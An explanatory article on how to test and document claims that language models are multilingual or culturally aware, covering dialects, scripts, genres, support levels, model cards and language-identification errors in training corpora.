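# Testing and documenting claims that a language model is multilingual or culturally aware

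## What "multilingual" and "culturally aware" claim

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers commonly call their models multilingual, often giving a number of languages, and sometimes call them culturally aware. Each label can refer to several different abilities, and the evidence needed to support it depends on which abilities the developer means.

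A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right tokens more probable. *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, Meta's documentation for its Llama 4 models of April 2025, lists a corpus of about 40 trillion tokens, including images, for one of them. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations to make it an assistant. Any ability the model has in Hindi comes from Hindi text in its training data and from cross-lingual transfer (ability in one language gained from training on another), not from grammar rules written into the program.

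Developers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe the usual practice as reporting one or more aggregate scores, each a single number that combines many results. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the documentation for a model released in 2026, reports one score of 88.4 percent for all the languages in MMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions.

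### Five meanings of "multilingual"

A developer who calls a model multilingual may be making any of these claims:

- Text in the language was in the training data.
- The model can produce the language.
- The model does named tasks well in the language, such as translating or answering health questions.
- The model is safe in the language: it refuses harmful requests and avoids harmful answers there too.
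- The developer supports the language, that is, accepts it as an intended use and stands behind it.

Release documents mix these claims. Google DeepMind's description of Gemma 4 opens with "multilingual support in over 140 languages", but further down, the same page lists support for "35+ languages" and pre-training on more than 140. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, also presents the larger number as languages used in training. The 140 is therefore a count of languages in the training corpus, and the narrower support claim covers about a quarter of them.

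Meta lists 12 supported languages for Llama 4, discloses that pre-training included 200, and treats use beyond the 12 as out of scope. Other developers may adapt the model to more languages, but they are then responsible for safe use. Support can also depend on the task. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama 4 supports image understanding only in English.

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested how much such meanings differ in five leading models of early 2026. They asked each model to list the languages it supports, using 20 differently worded English prompts. They then had it write a sentence in every language it listed and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. One of the five was Llama 4 Maverick, so their counts for it can be compared with Meta's own.

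| Llama 4 Maverick | Number of languages |
|---|---|
| Languages in the pre-training data | 200 |
| Languages the model listed when asked | 1 to 183, depending on the wording |
| Languages it listed and wrote recognisably in at least one run | 134 |
| Languages it listed and wrote recognisably in every run | 1 (English) |
| Languages Meta supports for text | 12 |
| Languages Meta supports for understanding images | 1 (English) |

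Because one wording drew a list of only one language, at most one language could appear in all 20 runs, whatever the model's real ability. The figure of 134, by contrast, is generous, since a sentence can be recognisably Zulu and still be bad Zulu. The experiment does show that a model's own account of the languages it speaks is poor evidence of what it can do. Mukherjee and colleagues also remark that no major provider publishes an official list of supported languages, but Meta publishes a list of 12.

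The same team gave the models tasks in 203 languages. GPT-5.4 translated best, but on a measure of overlap with a reference translation, it scored 45.5 when translating into English and only 35.4 when translating out of it. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at writing working code from instructions in many languages. The models were allowed to decline, but on most tasks they answered more than 94 percent of the time, often wrongly. The prompts may explain part of the failure, because the researchers machine-translated them, although they checked the quality of the translations. They also point out that a model can understand a language without being able to write it properly. For example, a model strong in Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, but write Mirandese poorly.

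Documented support for a language does not guarantee reliable judgement in it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared moral reasoning in six languages and found uneven results even in the Qwen and Gemma model families, whose developers advertise broad language support. The gap between English and languages such as Arabic and Hindi recurred. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2024 result in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in languages with less data. The result shows that a model can be fluent in a language but less safe in it. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result does not establish how wide the gap is today.

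It can also mislead when a developer doesn't claim support for a language. Web text labelled as one language usually contains others, so most models train on many languages by default. Peppin and colleagues give the example of the French company Mistral, which claimed support for only a handful of languages while multilingual users relied heavily on its models. They therefore consider it more useful to know how much deliberate effort and testing each language received than whether it appears in the corpus, though few developers disclose either.

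### Four meanings of "culturally aware"

"Culturally aware" is an even looser term than "multilingual", partly because researchers have no agreed definition of culture. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) surveys work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, and sorts it by which element of culture it concerns. These categories help distinguish the different things a developer might mean by the term.

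- Knowing facts: the model knows, for instance, that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north.
- Recognising norms: the model can tell what conduct a community expects, such as how far grown children should obey their parents.
- Reflecting values: the model's judgements about what matters resemble those of a particular population, which researchers often check against opinion surveys.
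- Adapting to a user: the model changes its answer to suit the customs of the person asking, including customs that the person only implies.

Success at one of these does not ensure success at the next. *CCBENCH* (2026) tests models on health questions from invented users whose messages hint at their customs. It found limited competence in most models, even when the prompt stated which customs the user followed. *The Culture Within* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a similar gap between recognising cultural information and acting on it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues that values are harder to observe than facts because people who share a value may apply it differently.

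A model can be fluent in a language without being familiar with its culture. Mukherjee and colleagues note that models often follow the norms of English-speaking cultures even when writing in another language.

### Language, variety, script, genre and institution

A claim about "Chinese" or "Arabic" doesn't specify which Chinese or Arabic. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) gives the example of a more specific label, yue-Hant-HK, taken from the international standard for labelling languages. The tag specifies the language, Cantonese (yue), and the script, or writing system, traditional Chinese characters (Hant). It also specifies the variety (a form of a language, such as a dialect or national standard), which here is the Cantonese of Hong Kong (HK).

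That tag also doesn't record genre or institution. A genre is a kind of text with its own purpose and style, such as a news report. A model's training data may include many Cantonese news reports but few Cantonese text messages. An institution is a body or set of rules particular to a country or community, such as Hong Kong's tax office. Institutions depend more on borders than on language, so a Spanish speaker in Mexico and one in Spain can ask the same question about income tax in nearly the same words and need different answers.

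### The six resource classes

Languages differ enormously in how much data exists for them, and researchers still describe the differences with a scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The team sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six groups by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data, meaning text or speech to which people have added the right answers, by counting datasets in two large catalogues. They measured unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages. They named the groups as if the languages were competing in a race.

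| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples | Data in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri | Virtually none |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo | Some unlabelled, almost no labelled |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish | A few labelled datasets |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew | Strong web presence, too little labelled |
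| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean | Much unlabelled, less labelled than class 5 |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish | Plenty of both |

Classes 0 and 1 contain 97 percent of the languages and, on these figures, two billion speakers. Many of these languages are small, but the classes are not defined by number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues open with two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and about 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers but only 5,500 articles when they wrote. A low-resource language is therefore one with little digital text and few available tests, however many speakers it has.

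The scheme is crude because it counts datasets without regard to their size or quality and treats Wikipedia as a stand-in for all online text. It is also dated. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reassigned languages to the classes, and Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) count ten Winners in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, compared with seven in the original table. Anyone who reports results by class should therefore say which list they used.

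The classes are still used because they still predict some model behavior. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models for long pieces of writing in 141 languages, all five reliably stayed in the requested language in class 5, and the clear differences between models appeared in classes 0 and 1. Languages in the lower classes are also tested less broadly. In the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, a typical class 5 language (a "Winner") is tested on 14 kinds of task. Languages in classes 0 to 2 are mostly tested on between one and three, and safety is almost never among them.

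### Where the remedies came from

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed several remedies for such vague claims, some for describing data and others for reporting results. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two NLP conferences, in 2009 and 2015, where between 33 and 81 percent of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English. Bender writes in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* that leaving the name out lends the work a "false veneer of language-independence".

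Their remedy was the data statement, a description that accompanies any dataset used to train or test a language system. It explains why the curators chose the texts, which language variety the texts are in (as a tag and in prose), who the speakers or writers were, and who added the labels. It also describes the situation in which people produced the language, including the intended audience, and the genre and topic. The full version belongs with the dataset, and papers that reuse the data include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

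Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, made a similar proposal for machine learning as a whole. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They explicitly said that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

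Model cards shifted the description from the data to the model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers for a one- or two-page document stating what a model is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs. They wanted results reported separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals (ranges that show how uncertain a score is). If developers could not publish details of the training data, they were asked to give at least the basic distribution of groups in it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it.

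Most large developers now publish what they call model cards, and the pages for Gemma 4 and Llama 4 descend from the original model card proposal. That proposal centred on breaking down results by group, which is the part most easily left out of such pages.

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues argue for it because a system can score 90 percent overall and still be wrong every time for one small group. They ask evaluators to decide and write down why they are testing, who designs the test, which groups they compare, when and where the test happens, and how they build the dataset. Some of these choices affect the results, and others affect the good or harm that the evaluation does to people, including those whose data it uses. Their running example was face recognition, and their groups were groups of people, but the method applies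 directly to languages and dialects.

### From tested cases to a label

All of these proposals depend on the fact that calling a model multilingual generalises over many cases, each with its own language, variety, script, genre and task, while the evidence comes only from particular cases. For example, good results on summarising Hong Kong news in traditional characters support a claim about answering health questions in Cantonese chat only if something connects the two, such as earlier results in which scores on both rose and fell together.

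The standard cannot be that a developer must test everything. There are more than 7,000 languages, nobody will test them all in every genre, and models do carry ability from one language to another. Extrapolation is reasonable where there is evidence that ability carries over, for example between two closely related languages on the same task. It is much less reasonable to extrapolate from Spanish to Quechua, or from translation to safety, based on an average.

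Evidence therefore supports a label such as "multilingual" or "culturally aware" only for the cases that somebody examined and other cases that good evidence links to those. The label may still be true for the remaining cases, as users of Mistral's models found, but the developer has not yet given anyone a reason to believe it.

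## Stating which languages, dialects and genres a claim covers

A claim such as "supports Arabic" becomes testable once the developer lists the combinations of language variety, script, genre and task that it covers. Each combination, called a cell, has its own test and its own score. For example, a cell for Hindi could be answering health questions in chat typed in Latin letters. The developer has to make several choices to draw up the list, starting with what to call the language.

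### Naming the language

Three systems of codes are in common use.

| System | Example | What the code records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 639-3 | arz | A language (Egyptian Arabic) | Script, country, genre, many dialects |
| BCP 47 | hi-Latn-IN | A language, with optional script and region (Hindi in Latin letters, India) | Genre, formality, mixing of languages |
| Glottolog | mand1415 | A place in a family tree of languages and dialects (Mandarin) | Script, country, genre |

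According to *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of text collections gathered from the web, most academic and industry software uses BCP 47 language tags. These tags, such as yue-Hant-HK for Hong Kong Cantonese, suit a claim best because they can record the most detail, although people often write only the language part. A region is also a poor substitute for a dialect. The tag ar-EG, for Arabic in Egypt, covers both the speech of Cairo and the quite different Sa'idi speech of the south.

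Some ISO codes, such as ara (Arabic), zho (Chinese) and que (Quechua), stand for a macrolanguage, a group of closely related languages that people sometimes treat as one. A dataset labelled zho may contain Mandarin, Cantonese or both, so researchers who need a single language have to guess. *LingBench++* (2025), a set of linguistic puzzles for language models, treats zho as Mandarin because Mandarin has the most speakers. *Goldfish* (2024), a project that trained small models for 350 languages, drew on some data labelled Ayacucho Quechua, some labelled Cusco Quechua and some labelled only "Quechua". The data labelled only "Quechua" could go into a general Quechua collection but not into either of the specific ones.

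Language codes can also be wrong. In ISO 639-3, als means Tosk Albanian, but *GlotLID* (2023) notes that one widely used language identification program uses it for Alemannic German. *Quality at a Glance* found Alemannic text labelled als in OSCAR, a large web corpus, so anyone who used the code to count Albanian text would have counted a German dialect. In another collection, 48 of the 417 language codes were for sign languages, although the collection consists of written text.

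Language code systems also disagree with one another. The study *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) had to remove or regroup languages when matching ISO codes to Glottolog, because Glottolog had no entry for some macrolanguages, split some languages in two and listed others as dialects. A developer should therefore give the code, the system it comes from and a plain name. Converting every test's labels to one form before comparing scores also helps. *GlotEval* (2025), a program for running many multilingual tests, converts zh, zho, cmn and similar labels to a language code plus a script, and records whether each match was exact or approximate and whether the result is a macrolanguage.

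Some varieties have no language code. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) reports that developers do not officially support dialects without a code, such as South Tyrolean, a German dialect of northern Italy, and that nobody tests models on them. Even Bavarian, which has a code, is missing from the large multilingual test suites. For varieties without a code, the developer has to say in words who speaks them and where.

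### Splitting a language into varieties

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing and a regional dialect for conversation and much of their texting. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) point out in *DialectalArabicMMLU* that the models they tested treat all of these varieties simply as Arabic. They had 3,135 English exam questions translated into five dialects and compared the models' scores in English, Standard Arabic and the dialects. Nineteen open models, all fairly small, averaged 62.8 percent in English, 51.9 in Standard Arabic and 47.7 in the dialects, ranging from 45.0 in Moroccan to 49.8 in Emirati. A much larger model, Jais-2 70B, scored 70.7 in Standard Arabic and 67.2 in the dialects, a gap of 3.5 points compared with 4.2 for the smaller models.

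The Moroccan questions also shared the fewest words with the Standard Arabic ones, which suggests that vocabulary overlap is a first clue to where a split matters. But it is an imperfect clue, because models did slightly worse on the Saudi questions than on the Egyptian and Emirati ones, even though the Saudi questions shared the most words with Standard Arabic.

Dialects within one country can differ as much as dialects from different countries. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) recruited speakers from six regions to rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese test items in their dialects without changing the correct answers. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals. They scored 0.4 points higher on the northern rewrites but 6.2 points lower on those from the central provinces around Hue. The team chose items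 rich in words that vary by region, so the losses on ordinary text may be smaller.

Model performance differs between dialects even in English, which has more training text than any other language. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave eight models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. When the models reasoned step by step, their scores were 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in African American English. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 91.1 percent in Standard American English and 88.0 percent in African American English.

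These losses are moderate. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found most models more accurate on dialogues in Standard Arabic than in dialect but called the gap "not drastic". The same models also translated less well into dialects than into Standard Arabic, though the automatic measures may exaggerate that difference because they work best on standardised languages. On tests of understanding, then, a model usually scores a few points lower in a dialect but is still useful. Even so, a loss of six points means six more wrong answers in every hundred, and only speakers of that dialect are affected.

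### Script, romanised writing and code-switching

Many people type their language in Latin letters even when it has its own script, a practice called romanisation. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India and found that 83 percent of the Hindi messages and 73 percent of the Telugu ones were romanised. Tests seldom include such text. According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), three well-known reading tests, XQuAD, MLQA and IndicQA, contain none. An exception is *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, by Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024), a reading test in 122 language variants that presents seven languages in two scripts each.

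Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort 3,153 of the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On average, the better models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages (those written in Latin letters) than on messages in native script, and the gap reached 24 points for Nepali. The four best models identified 65.4 percent of romanised emergencies and 66.8 percent of those in native script. Their main error was labelling non-emergencies as too vague to classify, which they did with 25.2 percent of romanised ones and 12.8 percent of those in native script.

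People who type in Latin letters might ask different questions, so the team used GPT-4o to convert the romanised messages to native script and ran the test again. A Qwen3 model's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost level with its 78.2 on messages originally written in native script, so its lower score on romanised messages was mainly due to the spelling.

Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *5-Dialects-BN*, separated the effect of script from that of dialect. They collected 6,000 utterances in five regional dialects of Bangla and presented each in both Bangla script and Latin letters. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46.4 in Bangla script to 40.1 in Latin letters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 38.0 to 24.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on the text in Latin letters when it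 was told to reason step by step first (32.5 against 25.4). Converting the text back to Bangla script did not help here, perhaps because the team used a fixed table of letters, whereas GPT-4o could use context to work out the intended word.

The size of the script gap varies by language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models process the two scripts of one language with largely separate internal units. Models translated romanised Hindi worse than Hindi in its own script, but translated romanised Russian nearly as well as Russian in Cyrillic. Each script of a language therefore needs its own cells until a test in that language shows that script makes little difference.

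None of the three code systems has a code for code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one conversation or sentence. Software that sorts text by language can also fail on mixed text. In *Language Diversity* (2025), three such programs were nearly perfect on news in Yoruba, Kinyarwanda and Amharic but did far worse on Reddit posts, where many writers switch to English. Jawad and colleagues removed heavily mixed items from their Bangla data, so their scores do not cover that kind of writing. A developer who wants to claim coverage of mixed text should describe the mixture in words, such as "Hindi with English words, in Latin letters".

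### Genre and register

According to *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026), the Bible is often the only large digital text in most of the world's languages. By August 2025, translators had finished the New Testament in 2,574 languages but the Old Testament in only 776. Even translating the Old Testament is hard for a program trained on the New Testament. In an English Bible, 8.1 percent of the words in a held-out portion of the New Testament did not occur in the portion used for training, compared with 25.9 percent of the words in the Old Testament.

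Everyday writing differs even more from scripture and encyclopaedia text. If a model's training text in a language is scripture, it will include words for "harvest" and "covenant", but perhaps none for "password", "overdraft" or "blood test". Encyclopaedia text supplies more of the modern vocabulary, but it describes things in the third person, in complete sentences and standard spelling. Chat consists largely of questions, requests and short replies, with abbreviations and words spelt by ear. Official forms are difficult because they use brief labels, such as "dependants" or "place of issue", with no surrounding sentence, and the meaning depends on the country's institutions.

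In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) trained small translation models for Kiriol, the creole language of Guinea-Bissau. The training data was about 36,000 sentences from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine. When tested on 1,000 everyday sentences from a dictionary, the models averaged 4.23 BLEU, which is very poor. Adding 300 to 600 everyday sentences to the training data raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points.

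The extra sentences came from the same dictionary as the test, so part of the gain may reflect the dictionary's style. A native speaker who rated samples of the translations saw little difference, because both sets were bad. The experiment is good evidence that religious text alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that a few hundred sentences will fix the problem. A large model with help from related languages would start from a better position than these small models.

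Languages also vary by register, the style suited to a particular situation. Javanese, for example, has casual and formal registers with different vocabulary. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 languages of Indonesia, found that every model handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese on every task, probably because people write the casual form more often. Good scores on Javanese chat are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles formal letters. The same comparison showed no consistent pattern in Sundanese or Madurese, so the Javanese result does not generalise even to neighbouring languages.

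The register of the training text also matters. For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers gave nine models further training on equal amounts of either formal or informal Québec French. Models trained on the formal text scored an average of 5.3 points higher on local expressions, even though one might expect such expressions to be more common in informal writing. Scores on two grammar tests barely changed, so a developer who tested only grammar would have missed this difference.

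A count of languages doesn't show which languages, dialects or genres were tested. Belebele covers 122 language variants, but its passages come only from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, which offer news, children's books and travel guides. Even large projects can report results by genre. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, gives separate scores for conversation, comments, social media posts and other kinds of text.

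### Task and level of support

The same dialect can lower a model's score slightly on one task and sharply on another. When Tran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on the Vietnamese of Nghe An and Ha Tinh provinces, its score on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73 to 70, but its score for finding an answer in a passage fell from 54.3 to 30.5. A claim about a dialect therefore has to name the task and say whether the model is reading the dialect or writing it, since reading Moroccan Arabic is a different task from replying in it.

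Each cell then needs a level of support. Four are enough:

- In the training data: the developer has found text of this kind in the corpus, but has no score for the cell.
- Tested: there is a published score, but the developer makes no promise about the cell.
- Supported: the model has reached a pass mark that the developer set before testing, and the developer accepts the cell as an intended use.
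- Not supported: the developer advises against relying on the model here, either because it failed a test or because there is too little evidence.

Meta already distinguishes Llama 4's supported languages from its training languages, but it doesn't divide either group by dialect or genre. Under the definitions above, a cell can be called supported only if it has been tested.

### Working through "supports Arabic"

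Suppose a developer plans to offer a chatbot in Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco and wants to say that it supports Arabic. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer lists Standard Arabic (arb) and three spoken varieties: Egyptian (arz), Levantine (apc) and Moroccan (ary). People may write any of them in Arabic or Latin letters. The genres are news, chat and official forms, including applicants' entries. The only task is answering questions about a text. Four varieties, two scripts and three genres make 24 combinations, and a second task would make 48.

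The budget allows eight tests. To choose them, the developer rates every cell on three points and multiplies the ratings:

- Users, from 0 (practically nobody writes this) to 3.
- Likely harm from a wrong answer: 1 for news, 2 for chat and 3 for official forms.
- Expected weakness: 1 for Standard Arabic, 2 for Egyptian and Levantine, and 3 for Moroccan, which had the lowest scores in the study by Altakrori and colleagues. Latin letters add 1, up to a maximum of 3.

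| Variety and script | News | Chat | Official forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Arabic letters | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 (test) | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 (test) |
| Standard, Latin letters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian, Arabic letters | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 (test) | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Egyptian, Latin letters | 0 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 (test) | 0 |
| Levantine, Arabic letters | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 (test) | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 |
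| Levantine, Latin letters | 0 | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Moroccan, Arabic letters | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 (test) | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 (test) |
| Moroccan, Latin letters | 0 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 (test) | 0 |

Seven cells score 8 or more, and each gets a test. The eighth test goes to Standard Arabic news, despite its low score, because the developer needs an easy cell to compare the others with. The eight tests cover every variety, both scripts and all three genres.

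Multiplying the ratings removes cells that nobody uses, but it can also give a low total to a cell with few users and very serious consequences. It is therefore sensible to test any cell where a wrong answer could lead to a death, whatever its total. The ratings for users can also miss people, because records of past conversations leave out those who gave up because the model did not understand them, and speakers of low-status dialects may avoid writing them online at all. It is better to ask speakers how they write as well. Writing habits can differ even between neighbouring languages. In the sample of maternal health messages, Hindi speakers mostly used Latin letters, while 253 of the 418 Marathi messages were in native script.

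Now suppose the pass mark is 80 percent. The model passes in five cells, narrowly misses in Egyptian chat in Latin letters with 76, and clearly fails in Moroccan chat in Latin letters and in Moroccan forms. The developer can then publish this:

| Level | Cells | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | In Arabic letters: Standard Arabic news and forms; Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan chat | 5 |
| Tested | Egyptian chat in Latin letters (76 percent) | 1 |
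| In the training data | In Arabic letters: Standard Arabic chat; Egyptian and Levantine forms; news in the three spoken varieties | 6 |
| Not supported | Failed: Moroccan chat in Latin letters; Moroccan forms in Arabic letters. Untested: everything else in Latin letters | 12 |

The sixteen untested cells appear in the last two rows, six in one and ten in the other. Evidence from a neighbouring cell can raise or lower an untested cell's level. For example, Levantine chat in Latin letters is among the ten, even though the corpus probably contains some. The model missed the pass mark in both of the Latin-letter cells that the developer tested, which is a reason to expect the same here.

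A product description with room for only one sentence can still specify "Supports Standard Arabic news and official forms, and Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan chat, in Arabic letters" instead of "supports Arabic". A clinic in Casablanca whose patients type in Latin letters would then know to look for another product or run its own test.

### Merging cells and knowing when to stop

One objection is that listing every combination of dialect, script, genre and task would be endless. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) count more than 26 dialects of Arabic and hundreds of sub-dialects in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*. With two scripts, three genres and two tasks, 26 dialects alone make 312 combinations.

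Most of those cells can be merged or left untested without misleading anyone, if the developer follows stated rules. Two cells can share a test when several models have scored about the same on both, within a margin fixed in advance, and when a mistake in either would do little harm. With a margin of 3 points, northern Vietnamese can be merged with standard Vietnamese, from which it differed by 0.4 points, but the dialects around Hue, which scored 6.2 points lower than the standard, cannot. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, uses similar rules to sort data. It merges Dari and Iranian Persian because they differ little, and drops the general label for Chinese because it has good labels for the individual languages.

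Eida and colleagues tested three small models on exam questions after replacing grammatical features of Cairo Arabic with Sa'idi Arabic ones. Changing one feature shifted scores by less than 2 points, while changing several lowered them by as much as 3.9 points. The team left vocabulary and spelling unchanged, so real Sa'idi text might lower scores further.

Similar averages can also hide answers that change with dialect. On one test with several features changed, the model NileChat-4B got 36 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairo speech wrong in Sa'idi. Of those it had answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got 33 percent wrong in Cairo speech. These losses nearly cancel in the average. For these reasons, a developer might merge Sa'idi with Cairo speech for news and chat but keep it separate for medical questions. The merged cell should name both varieties and include real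 text from each, so that "Egyptian" is not taken to mean only Cairo speech.

A developer can stop splitting cells when a further split would not change any cell's level of support, or when people do not write differently in the genre concerned. Printed official forms, for instance, are in Standard Arabic in both Cairo and the south of Egypt. Sometimes a developer has to stop because no speakers are available to write and check the questions, or because each cell would have too few questions for a meaningful score. This does not show that the varieties are alike, so the developer should count the cell as untested rather than merge it with another.

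The developer may need to revise these decisions, because a new model may close one gap and open another, and users may appear in a cell rated 0. If Sa'idi speakers begin to report wrong answers, the developer should split the Egyptian cell and test Sa'idi separately.

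## Measuring which languages and genres the training data contain

A developer can place a cell at the level "in the training data" only after finding text of that kind and counting it. Web pages rarely carry reliable labels, so the count takes five steps:

1. Identify the language of each document and, where possible, of each line.
2. Have speakers of the language check a random sample of what the software labelled.
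3. Flag or remove mislabelled pages, machine-translated text and text that programs generated to fill websites.
4. Classify the rest by genre and source.
5. Count it, separately for pretraining and for later training.

### Identifying the language

Nobody can read a billion pages, so software has to make the first pass at identifying their languages. A language identifier learns which sequences of letters are common in each language, then picks the language that best fits a new text. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one called UniLID. It stores how often short pieces of words occur in each language, estimates how probable a new sentence would be in each, and chooses the language with the highest probability. In one test, it was right 69 percent of the time when trained on five samples of each language, and 93 percent when trained on 50.

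Language identification programs are nearly perfect on major languages, but they confuse close relatives such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. They also do badly on rare languages, for which their own training text is scarce and often noisy. On a test of closely related varieties, UniLID made many mistakes, with an F1 of 0.72, though it did better than the widely used fastText, which scored 0.53.

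Published accuracy figures for language identifiers mostly come from clean text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight identifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and varieties, labelled by native speakers. GlotLID scored 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only the languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop. On the other hand, the team used existing identifiers to find lines for the volunteers to label, so the test leaves out text that all of those identifiers miss. GPT-5, a 2025 chatbot model, scored 70.3 on a mixed set of tests covering 1,351 languages, compared with 90.0 for GlotLID.

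Some lines have no single right label. Of 2,043 lines that volunteers had given two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic. A count of Egyptian Arabic therefore depends on where the labellers draw the boundary with Standard Arabic, and the developer should write down the rule for drawing it.

Giving a whole document one language label also hides any other languages in it. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, analysed about a million volumes from Harvard's library. The library's catalogue listed 241 languages. Language-detection software found 254 when it assigned one main language to each volume, and 379 when it labelled short passages. One volume catalogued as Latin was about 61 percent French and 38 percent Latin, apparently a translation printed with the original. Some of the 379 languages are probably mistakes, though, because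 rare languages receive a disproportionate share of false labels.

### Why rare languages attract false labels

Suppose a crawl (a bulk download of web pages) contains 1 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in language X. A language identifier correctly labels 95 percent of those 10,000 and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of the rest as X.

| Actual language | Pages | Pages labelled X |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | 9,500 |
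| Any other | 999,990,000 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,009,490 |

Only 9,500 of the 1,009,490 pages labelled X, or 0.9 percent, are in X. The identifier rarely labels a page in another language as X, but there are about 100,000 times as many pages in other languages as in X.

An error rate of 0.1 percent is realistic. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID averaged 0.1 percent on 76 mostly well-covered languages, and the other identifiers had rates between 0.2 and 1.4 percent. GlotLID's average across 1,351 languages was 0.006 percent. Even at 0.006 percent, about 14 percent of the pages labelled X would be right. The rate would have to fall to about one in a million for 90 percent to be right. The basic version of UniLID starts by treating every language as equally likely. This suits a balanced test but makes false labels more common on the web, where a few languages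 dominate.

A second filter can help. Suppose the developer keeps only pages containing words typical of X, and this filter retains 90 percent of the true pages and 0.1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 8,550 true pages and about 1,000 false ones, so about 90 percent of the remaining pages are in X. A real filter will do worse if the false pages are in a closely related language that shares those words. FineWeb2, a public corpus of web text in more than a thousand languages, uses word lists as filters. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) points out that FineWeb2's builders applied these lists only to languages in which they had measured more than 10 percent contamination.

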